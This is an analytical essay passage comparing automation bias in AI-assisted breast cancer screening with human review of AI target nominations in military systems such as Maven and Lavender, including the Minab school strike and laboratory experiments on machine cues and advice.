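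A lower threshold cannot explain the whole difference, because d′ was also lower for the study radiologists (about 1.3) than for the original decisions (about 2.4). The original radiologists had information about symptoms and earlier biopsies that the study radiologists lacked. The comparison also favours the original decisions because recalling a woman at screening is one way her cancer gets diagnosed.

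Still, the more cancers readers expect, the more women they will probably recall. Lång and colleagues designed MASAI to use this effect. They let radiologists see the scores partly in the hope of reducing false alarms among low-risk examinations and missed cancers among high-risk ones.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this change of threshold, which can benefit a screening programme, from following the software when it is wrong. The distinction matters less to a woman whose cancer has a low score. Her reader will need stronger evidence to recall her, whether because cancer is rare among low-scoring examinations or because the reader trusts the score. AI also cut the average reading time per examination in their experiment from 21 to 13 seconds, but this doesn't show whether the radiologists searched less or just decided sooner.

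### Changing the display or warning the reader

Two simpler remedies are to delay the marks and to warn readers that the software makes mistakes. Kunar's laboratory study supports the delay, since people missed fewer cancers when they searched first. MASAI used the delay only in part, because its radiologists saw the software's score before they looked at the images. PRAIM likewise held back the alert but showed the "normal" tag in the list of cases. A radiologist can therefore search the images without seeing any marks but still know the software's rating of the whole case beforehand.

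Warnings have had mixed results. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* supports them, but a video about AI's weaknesses had no significant effect when Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested it. A general warning also doesn't help a reader tell which unmarked cases deserve more suspicion. A reader who responds by doubting every case may catch more of the cancers the software missed, but will probably also recall more healthy women.

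### Cancers that the software scored as low risk

The harm from older CAD depended on both how often it missed cancers and how readers reacted when it did. In the 2004 experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, readers with CAD found about 15 percentage points fewer of the visible cancers that the software had missed than readers without it. If the software misses 27% of cancers, as in the earlier British trial, that reaction lowers overall sensitivity by about 4 points. If better software missed only 10%, a hypothetical figure, the same reaction would lower it by 1.5 points, which the software's benefits could easily outweigh. A screening programme can therefore improve even if its readers rely on the absence of a warning as much as before.

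MASAI's published results allow a rough estimate of the share of low-scoring cancers that the radiologists found. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, they found 36 cancers with scores of 1 to 9. At the trial's final rate, about 62 interval cancers would follow in a group of that size. If 55% of those had scores below 10, as in the Norwegian data, the radiologists missed about 34 low-scoring cancers and found roughly half. The same calculation suggests they found 88% of cancers with a score of 10.

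The true figure for the lower scores may be worse than half. The Norwegian share came from screening without AI, and AI support should especially help radiologists find high-scoring cancers, so low-scoring ones should make up more of those they miss. Some of the 36 cancers may also have been found because of a lump or other symptom, which prompted about a quarter of the recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9.

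However, these cancers may be hard for any reader to see, so finding only half would not prove that the low scores misled anyone. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 37.

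The results for lobular cancer, which can be subtle on a mammogram, may hint at harm. Radiologists in MASAI found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI and 40 without it, even though they found more invasive cancers overall with AI. The difference could be due to chance. Hernström and colleagues considered whether the AI tends to give lobular cancers low scores, but noted that an earlier study of past mammograms did not support this.

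PRAIM allows a more direct comparison because its software also processed the control group's mammograms. The table shows what happened to examinations that the software tagged as normal in each group.

| Examinations tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
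| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists in the AI group found cancer a little over half as often in examinations tagged normal as those in the other group, which could mean the tag made them less careful. But they sent just as many of these examinations to a consensus discussion and recalled slightly more, which doesn't fit a general reluctance to question the tag. There were only 45 cancers in total, so chance could explain the gap. Radiologists also chose when to use the viewer, which could have put fewer cancers in the AI group. Those in the AI group spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert, but easier images would also take less time.

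MASAI could provide a better test by comparing low-scoring women who had one reader and a visible score with similar women in the control group, who had two readers and no score. The researchers did not run the software on the control group's images during the trial, but Lång said in January 2026 that her team was now doing so, according to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The team was also reviewing the interval cancers to see which had been visible at screening.

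## How machine target nominations are made and reviewed

In target review, as in much AI-supported mammography, people usually see the machine's suggestion before they judge the evidence. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to help analysts get through drone footage. The system's main contractor is the data company Palantir. Much of the system is secret, and more is publicly known about the steps of a review than about how well people carry them out.

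### From sensor feed to strike

A US Army exercise in 2020 followed the simplest form of this process. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), which reprints part of a Bloomberg report, describes soldiers at a base in North Carolina studying satellite images that an AI program had just searched. The program had picked out a decommissioned tank, and the soldiers had to confirm the choice before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

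A real operation involves more people and more decisions:

| Step | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | An image or video with a box around an object, and a label | Whether the label is right |
| Nomination | The accepted detection, or an existing intelligence record | Whether the object or place meets the commander's criteria for a target |
| Identity, civilian and legal checks | Intelligence about the target and its surroundings | Whether an attack would be lawful, and how to limit harm to civilians |
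| Weapon | A ranked list of available weapons | Which one to use |
| Approval | The proposed strike | Whether to go ahead |

Maven combines data on one map from sources that can include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Analysts previously had to consult several disconnected systems, and Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, estimated that they spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

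Computer-vision models search the images for the kinds of object they have learned to recognise, and each detection appears on the screen in a yellow box. A targeting officer with the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army unit that developed Maven for artillery targeting, explains the next steps in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. Analysts accept or reject the detections, and their answers also help developers improve the models. The models he describes can recognise missile launchers, towed artillery, radars and ships, among other things.

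Before an accepted label becomes a target, the staff compare it with three documents that the commander approved earlier. One lists the kinds of enemy equipment most worth attacking, another sets the standard that information must meet before the staff treat something as a target, and the third gives guidance on how and when to attack. Detections then go to Maven's Target Workbench, where the staff rank them by priority.

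Some nominations start from an existing record instead of a new detection. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can ask for lists of targets of a certain type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. This became possible after Maven gained a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, in late 2024. An analyst may have labeled a building on such a list years ago, in which case a reviewer has to ask whether the label is still correct.

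The legal and civilian-harm checks narrow the list to what Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) calls "lawful valid targets". *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, reports that the whole process has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Specialists in civilian harm may also map the area, check for civilians and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Their review had become routine in recent years but was never mandatory.

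Maven ranks the available weapon options, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike from the same screen and watch its effects. Someone comparing two aircraft at this stage is no longer checking whether the object is a gun, so a wrong label that survives the early checks may get little further scrutiny.

### How often the labels are right

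The most widely repeated accuracy figures are 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* attributes them to US military testing as of 2024 and describes them as rates of correctly identifying objects. The figures come from Bloomberg's reporting in February 2024. Reports usually quote them without the number of images, the test conditions or the rule for scoring an answer.

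Because the scoring rule is missing, 60% could be either the share of real military objects that the software finds or the share of its boxes that have the right label. In the first case, 40 of every 100 objects have no box, and the reviewer mainly has to notice them. In the second, 40 of every 100 boxes are wrong, and the reviewer mainly has to reject them. The CAD evaluations reported sensitivity and false marks separately for this reason.

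The Army has analysts work with Maven, and neither figure measures how accurate the two are together. Suppose that 60 of 100 boxes are right, and that an analyst judges 84% of the right boxes and 84% of the wrong ones correctly. The analyst would accept about 50 right boxes and 6 wrong ones, so 11% of the accepted boxes would be wrong. But people and software may find the same images difficult. If the analyst caught only half of the wrong boxes and still accepted 50 of the right ones, 28% of the accepted boxes would be wrong. If the analyst accepted every box, 40% would be wrong.

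Accuracy also depends heavily on the place. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, reports that models with success rates of 70% in Afghanistan had rates of only 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. Snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also caused problems. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm get worse as the weather changed, and had worked with its developers to improve it. They could do this in an exercise, where they had regular contact with the developers and could find out what the targets really were.

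### How fast reviewers work

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Pigman's *AI at war* (2026) gives a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after the first three weeks. Manson's figures, in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), are for targets processed, which are not necessarily struck. Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them.

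These totals don't measure how long anyone spent on a target. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but the staff could prepare targets before the war and work on several at once. Officials told Bloomberg that much of the list of proposed targets in Iran took several minutes to prepare, while such lists had taken hours in past conflicts. The administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack also left less time to finalise the targets.

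Leaders of the 18th Airborne Corps want to make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. According to Probasco, the corps had already matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If all 20 did nothing but review targets, each person would have 72 seconds per decision at that rate. Probasco's staffing figure comes from exercises held before the Iran war, although Tech Brew applies it to the war itself.

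Manson describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, with little idea why the software had flagged them. This is one man's experience, and it doesn't show how many of the suggestions were wrong. Quick acceptance would be reasonable if nearly all of them were right and a later check caught the rest, so the clicking alone doesn't establish automation bias. Radiologists did the opposite with the older CAD marks, rejecting nearly all of them.

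The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision, GZERO Media reports. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in March 2026 that AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react. The CSIS analysts argue that Maven can speed up targeting without reducing analytical rigour or the quality of judgement. They infer this from the software's features, which let users assign tasks and validate the labels. Those features give people a chance to catch errors, but the CSIS article's performance evidence is about speed and staffing, not how many errors people catch.

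Critics have no data on error rates either. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, warned that approval could become "a mere formality" because people rely on the machine's output. Manson argues that the pace is making it harder for people to cross-check. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to the news agency AFP on Maven's performance in Iran. A person could approve every strike, as the military says, and still check very little, as the critics say.

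### Lavender and the nomination of people

Israel has used several AI systems to choose targets in Gaza. According to Tech Brew, a former Israeli chief of staff said one system could generate about 100 targets per day, compared with about 50 per year before it existed.

The Israeli army reportedly used software called Lavender to nominate people as targets. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published an account based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, who said the software rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said the army knew that about 10% of the nominations were errors. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each nomination, mainly to make sure the person was a man.

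The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is accurate, the check would have removed few of the errors. Among 1,000 nominated people, 100 would be wrongly nominated, and checking their sex could exclude only the women among them. A man whose phone records resembled a militant's would pass. To find the mistake, a reviewer would have to go back through the intelligence behind the rating, because membership of an armed group, unlike a tank, is not visible in an image. Radiologists also spend about twenty seconds on some screening mammograms, but they have all the images they need for the decision on the screen.

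The 10% figure is also hard to compare with an error rate in mammography, because an army that checks a sample of nominations against its own intelligence may repeat the mistakes in that intelligence.

### The strike near Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a man called Barakat home from work at an olive press, he later told the American broadcaster NPR. Helicopters attacked the vehicle, killing both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm.

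Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that most American surveillance was focused on the compound, and that Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack. On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The disputed judgement is that its occupants were a threat, and detecting the vehicle is not in itself evidence of that.

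It is less clear whether the commander relied on anything else the software displayed, such as a label suggesting the vehicle was hostile. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Bloomberg investigation reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a total of at least 168.

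The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, on land that was once part of the base. Amnesty International, which Livingstone cites, found from satellite images that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, commercial images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database that informs targeting, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

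The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images from 2018, which would have been about eight years old by then. The officials may have had older or poorer images than reported, or the images may have shown signs of a school that nobody recognised. Checking the site again would have helped in either case.

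According to officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, the site went into Maven with its outdated classification, along with other potential targets, and came out as one of those recommended for the first day. The original error was in a record that people had failed to correct, and nothing the officials have described suggests that a computer-vision model mistook a school for a military building. It is not public how much of the recommendation came from Maven's ranking and how much from the planners, who had put Revolutionary Guard naval forces high on their list.

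The officials blamed some CENTCOM staff for relying too much on the software. These staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies.

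If Maven had no function for flagging outdated records in February, correct and outdated records would both have appeared without a warning, so the absence of a warning would have been no evidence that a record was correct. By contrast, an unmarked mammogram gave readers some evidence, because the software had searched it for cancer.

A review by CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm was another chance to catch the error, but the team did not review the Minab site, partly because of staff cuts and partly because planners chose not to involve it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the target.

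The software had a smaller role in early reports. In March, officials told the New York Times that the strike was probably a human error and unlikely to have resulted from new technology. The later findings are compatible with this, since failing to update a record and expecting a machine to detect the outdated information are both human errors. However, those findings come from anonymous officials who described an unpublished investigation to reporters.

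In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this went beyond negligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. That finding concerns the United States' duty to the people in the building and does not depend on whether a person or a program made the mistake.

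The Pentagon's own report could establish more about the software's role, including what Maven displayed about the site and who looked at it. Officials said the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Members of both houses of Congress were trying to force its release through the annual defence bill.

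## Experiments in which people searched for military targets with machine cues

There are no public figures for how many wrong nominations reviewers catch in real operations. Researchers can count such errors in a simulation because they place the targets themselves, so they know when the machine's advice is wrong. In some experiments the machine gives a cue, such as an arrow or outline that points to a possible target, much like a CAD mark on a possible cancer. In others it gives an answer, such as "enemy aircraft", which is more like a suggested rating.

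### A cued tank beside a more important target

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested whether a cue to one target makes people overlook a more important one nearby. Their 16 participants were eight Army personnel, most of whom worked with an officer training programme, and eight civilians from the University of Illinois. Each sat in a small room with hilly landscapes projected on the walls and played a scout looking for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. Special glasses simulated a helmet-mounted display, which lays symbols over the wearer's view.

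For every tank and half of the mines, an arrow showed the direction of the target and turned into an aiming symbol when the target came into view. Soldier targets were never cued. The cues were always right, so the experiment shows what happens when a machine makes no false nominations but leaves some targets uncued.

In 10% of the trials, the landscape also contained a nuclear device. It never had a cue, and it always appeared near a tank or a soldier. The researchers told participants that reporting it took precedence over reporting anything else, and it contrasted more with the background than the other targets did.

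People found mines much faster with a cue than without one, and about as accurately. But they reported the nuclear device in 53% of trials when it appeared beside a cued tank, compared with 72% when it appeared beside an uncued soldier. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.002).

It may not be entirely due to the cue either. Every tank had a cue and no soldier did, so the trials with and without a cue also differed in which object appeared with the nuclear device. A tank might have distracted people more than a soldier even without an arrow pointing to it. The mines would have allowed a cleaner comparison, because only half of them had cues, but the nuclear device never appeared with a mine.

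The rules of the task also contributed. People could report only one object per trial, and the landscape went dark once they had done so. Anyone who reported the tank first had no further chance to find the nuclear device. Suppose each object has a constant chance of catching someone's eye in any given second, and people report whichever they notice first. The odds of reporting the nuclear device then equal the rate at which people notice it divided by the rate at which they notice the other object:

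- beside an uncued soldier, 0.72 / 0.28 ≈ 2.6
- beside a cued tank, 0.53 / 0.47 ≈ 1.1

If people notice a cued tank 2.3 times as fast as an uncued soldier, that alone would produce the whole difference. They did find the tanks much faster.

On this explanation, people settled for the cued target and may not have looked at the nuclear device at all. They still made a mistake, since they knew that something more important might be nearby and could have checked before reporting the tank. A military reviewer who closes an image immediately after judging the machine's nomination could make the same mistake. A radiologist, by contrast, can keep looking at a mammogram after judging the marks.

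The closest comparison in mammography is cancers on images where the software marked only other places. In the 2004 experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, readers with CAD recalled fewer of the visible cancers of this kind than readers without it. The gap of 12 percentage points is smaller than the 19 points for the nuclear device, but both experiments had serious weaknesses in their comparison groups. When the same team compared the same readers with and without CAD, the loss was only about 5 points. In both fields, then, pointing out one thing can make people miss another, but the experiments are too different to show where the effect is larger.

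People reported tanks and soldiers 98% of the time. Some of the gap between that rate and the lower figures for the nuclear device must arise because the device always appeared with another target and people could report only one, whereas tanks and soldiers usually appeared alone. The device was also rare, and the gap looks like the effect of rarity that Evans and colleagues found when they inserted cancers into routine screening.

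### The design and reliability of the cue

Yeh and colleagues also compared two ways of displaying the symbols. In the first, the aiming symbol lay over the target and moved with the landscape as the wearer's head turned. In the second, it stayed at a fixed place on the display and meant only that the target was somewhere in view. People reported the nuclear device 17% more often with the first design. The difference was statistically significant only when the device stood beside a soldier, and those trials had no cue, so a more precise cue cannot be the reason. The researchers suggested that having the other symbols, such as compass headings along the horizon, move with the landscape kept people's attention on it.

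With that design, people were also less accurate at telling friendly tanks and soldiers from enemy ones, which they did by checking which way the figure faced. The aiming symbol could have hidden some detail, but accuracy also fell for soldiers, who had no symbol over them. The researchers could not explain the drop.

Patterson and Kunar found a related result with mammograms. They replaced marks on the image with a message beside it, and people still missed more of the unflagged cancers. Neither experiment suggests that moving the cue away from the image is enough to keep people from missing targets the machine has not flagged.

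Real cues are sometimes wrong. *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001) describes an experiment in which 16 military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets, with cues that were right either 100% or 75% of the time. Yeh's doctoral thesis on the same problem, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), found that cues again drew attention away from unexpected targets. But people noticed more of the unexpected targets beside a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable. The realism of the images did not directly affect people's trust in the display.

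If people learn that a cue can be wrong, they have a reason to look around before accepting it. Zheng and colleagues found the opposite in a laboratory study, where radiologists missed more cancers in unmarked areas when the marks were less accurate, possibly because false marks take up time and attention. A scout who finds that an arrow points to something other than a tank might be suspicious of the next arrow, but a radiologist who has to reject several marks on every case learns little from one more. Both effects could operate at once, and the balance would depend on how many false cues there are and how long each one takes to reject.

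It is hard to say how accurate a military cueing system needs to be. According to *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017), earlier reviews that pooled many studies had found that automation interferes with performance when its reliability falls below about 70%. Monfort warned that this figure combined very different tasks and needed testing before being applied to finding and identifying vehicles. *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018), written partly by researchers from the US Army and the Air Force Academy, examined the same question for imagery laid over a soldier's view.

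The same threshold is unlikely to apply to every aid. If reliability means the share of marks that fall on a cancer, the older CAD software was far below 70%, but experienced readers could quickly reject most of the false marks. A much more accurate system could do more harm if its few errors were hard to recognise. Maven's reported accuracy of 60% therefore doesn't show that it makes analysts perform worse, even though it is below 70%.

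### Misuse and disuse

Researchers call relying on an aid too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse". Misuse includes both commission and omission errors. Disuse is rejecting or ignoring help that would have improved the decision.

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, from Cameron University in Oklahoma and the Army Research Laboratory, ran three experiments with nearly 275 students, who had to detect targets by eye. The researchers examined how useful the students thought an automated aid was, how that affected their use of it, and whether they relied differently on a machine and on a person.

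An invented example shows why reducing one problem can increase the other. Suppose an analyst and an aid each judge the same 100 images:

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst right | 45 | 15 |
| Analyst wrong | 25 | 15 |

The analyst gets 60 right working alone. Copying the aid every time raises this to 70, but loses 15 answers that the analyst had right. Ignoring the aid every time misses 25 corrections. Someone who always knew which to believe would get 85. A warning about the aid's errors might reduce the 15 losses, but it would also make the analyst more likely to reject some of the 25 corrections.

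Readers in the British CAD trial also showed disuse. They missed the cancer in about 12% of their readings of correctly marked cancers. Accepting every mark would have avoided these misses but would be impractical in ordinary screening.

Disuse can be just as serious in war. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

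### Cadets with right and wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. To make the two groups more alike, they included only members of the public who had attended university and were no older than 25.

Participants used a guide to wing and tail shapes to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft obscured and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They received no advice in some rounds. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it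 was wrong.

The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against the guide. Adjusted for practice scores, background in AI and other differences, the estimated chance of switching to the AI's wrong answer was 8.3% for cadets (confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

The difference may not be due to military training. Cadets had answered 77% of the practice rounds correctly and the public 52%, about the same as guessing between two options. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to someone else's. Adjusting for the practice scores did not remove the difference, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the cadets knew more about AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that training was the cause.

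They also conclude that people rejected right advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. The published figures for the cadets are 44.4% and 3.9%. These percentages are misleading, because they seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 such rounds, which is close to the 516 the paper counts. A cadet who was right from the start, received right advice and kept the same answer would therefore count as having rejected the advice.

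A rough correction is possible. Suppose that half of the 516 pieces of advice were right, and that the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice. The paper's counts of 229 "rejections" of right advice and 20 switches to wrong advice then imply the following:

| | Cadet right at first | Cadet wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice right | 199 rounds, nothing to correct | 59 rounds, about 29 corrected |
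| AI advice wrong | 199 rounds, 20 switched to the wrong answer | 59 rounds, advice agreed with the mistake |

On these assumptions, cadets rejected right advice in about half of the rounds where it could have helped, and accepted wrong advice in about a tenth of the rounds where it could have hurt. The estimate for right advice is particularly uncertain, because a slightly different split between right and wrong advice would change it considerably. Disuse still looks more common than misuse, but the gap is much smaller than in the published percentages.

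Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested as when they described it as still undergoing testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that cadets were well calibrated, meaning that they trusted the advice about as much as it deserved. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The result shows that people listen to claims about reliability, which is useful if the claims are true but dangerous otherwise. The questionnaire in the 2004 mammography experiment suggested a related problem, since few readers noticed that the software had become much worse than in the trial they remembered.

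The cadets followed advice from the supposed human analyst about as often as advice from the AI. Some of what seems like a particular tendency to defer to machines may therefore be a general willingness to take advice. The mammography experiments described earlier did not test this, because they never gave readers the same suggestion from a colleague.

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. That claim is too strong if automation bias includes over-reliance on cues, because the 2001 drone experiment had already tested military personnel with cues that were sometimes wrong. The cadet experiment measured only commission errors. Participants always received advice before they could change an answer, so the experiment could not show what people do when a machine fails to flag something.

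### Agreement with mammography and its limits

Evidence from both fields indicates that cues can make people miss what a machine has not pointed out, and that people reject some of the help that would have improved their decisions. The results differ more on who resists wrong advice and when. Even the very experienced radiologists tested by Dratsch and colleagues chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with an error rate of 8.3% for the cadets. But the cadets chose between two answers, had a guide to check them against, and committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas the radiologists chose among several categories and saw the suggestion while they were still deciding.

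The order of decisions may therefore explain some of the cadets' success. It resembles the intended order for CAD, whereas someone who reviews a nomination usually sees the machine's suggestion first. The cadets' results also came from rounds in which the aircraft's visible features were enough to identify it. The researchers left the harder rounds out of the main comparison because one feature was completely hidden. Those rounds were closer to nominations that depend on intelligence the reviewer cannot inspect.

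None of these target experiments reproduced the combination of rare targets and poor feedback that radiologists face in routine screening. Every trial in the 1998 experiment contained a real target, so the experiment could not measure how often people would accept a false one or how they would search when most scenes were empty. About half of the advice to the cadets was wrong, so they had many chances to notice that it was unreliable, although they may not have recognised the errors.

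Neither the 1998 experiment nor the West Point study recruited participants for their experience as imagery analysts. The 1998 experiment used computer-rendered landscapes based on real terrain. The West Point aircraft task was part of a survey that took cadets a median of 12 minutes. Cadets received a small course credit for completing it, and no wrong answer could harm anyone. Without comparable tests of working analysts on operational imagery, the error rates from these experiments cannot be used to estimate those of a targeting cell.

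Students may behave differently from experienced personnel, but comparing the two groups does not isolate the effect of military experience. *Leading the Convoy*, a study of how people use advice when they choose a route, included 126 undergraduates with an average age of 19 and 29 members of special operations forces with an average age of 38, so any difference between the groups could come from age as easily as from training. Kahn and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the public sample to the cadets' age, but the cadets had not yet begun their careers as officers.

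Experienced people cannot show their skill in a simulation that leaves out what they know. Army participants in the 1998 experiment searched the fronts of hills before the valleys, because soldiers avoid being caught on low ground. The researchers had not placed the targets according to military tactics, so the soldiers' training was of little use, and the civilians found the cued targets faster than the soldiers did.

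## Which findings carry over from mammography to target review

A finding from mammography carries over to target review only if its cause is also present there. Three findings could carry over: readers found fewer of the cancers that the software had not marked, they often accepted wrong ratings, and they rejected nearly all false marks. The table shows how differences between the two tasks affect these findings. "Stronger" means a difference gives more reason to expect the same behaviour from military reviewers, "weaker" means it gives less reason, and "inapplicable" means the finding or its figures have no bearing on that part of the work.

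| Part of the task | Breast screening | Target review | Effect on the clinical findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person examines | The whole image | Sometimes an image, often a list of nominations | Unmarked cancers: inapplicable to someone who only checks a list. Wrong ratings: stronger |
| Base rate | About 5 cancers per 1,000 women | Unknown, but most nominations may be correct | Rejecting false marks: weaker |
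| Time per case | Often under a minute, with all the images on screen | Disputed, and the evidence may be elsewhere | Wrong ratings: stronger, but inapplicable if there is no time to check at all |
| What counts as correct | A diagnosis of cancer, then or later | A right label, a military use and a lawful attack | Measured error rates: inapplicable |
| Feedback | Test results and later diagnoses | Incomplete, and often from the same intelligence | Relying on missing marks: stronger |
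| Opponent | None | Hides and deceives | Measured accuracy: inapplicable. Accepting wrong ratings: stronger |
| Which error kills | Mainly a missed cancer | A wrong approval, or a missed threat | Acceptable trade-offs between errors: inapplicable |
| Second person | Sometimes decides without seeing the first result | Usually sees the nomination | Benefit of a second reader: weaker |

### Searching an image and checking a list

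A reader using CAD is responsible for the whole mammogram, including the unmarked parts, whereas a reviewer working through a list of nominations is asked to judge only the entries on it. The finding about unmarked cancers therefore applies to an analyst who studies an image with boxes on it, but not to the list reviewer. The finding about wrong ratings applies to both, but especially to the list reviewer, because every entry comes with a proposed answer.

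Newer evidence suggests that readers search a little less when AI misses a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten British readers, whose sensitivity on such cases fell from 71% to 39% with the AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that on these cases their eyes paused 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. That 6% drop is small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so the readers probably looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them. An analyst studying a satellite image could also search too little, or look at a target and dismiss it. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, but an object in drone video may be visible only briefly, which makes video harder to check.

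### How often the machine is right

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists evidence of this among radiologists, airport security officers and drivers. In a simulated baggage search cited by *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. An analyst who watches mostly empty terrain should have the same problem.

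CAD taught radiologists to dismiss its marks, because nearly all of them were false. A person checking a list of mostly correct target nominations learns the opposite habit, because the machine's mistakes are rare and each correct nomination is another reason to accept the next. Sorting the mammograms by risk does not make the two tasks much more alike. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher who studies visual search, calculated in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that removing half of all mammograms would raise the share with cancer only from 0.4% to 0.8%.

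### Time, truth and feedback

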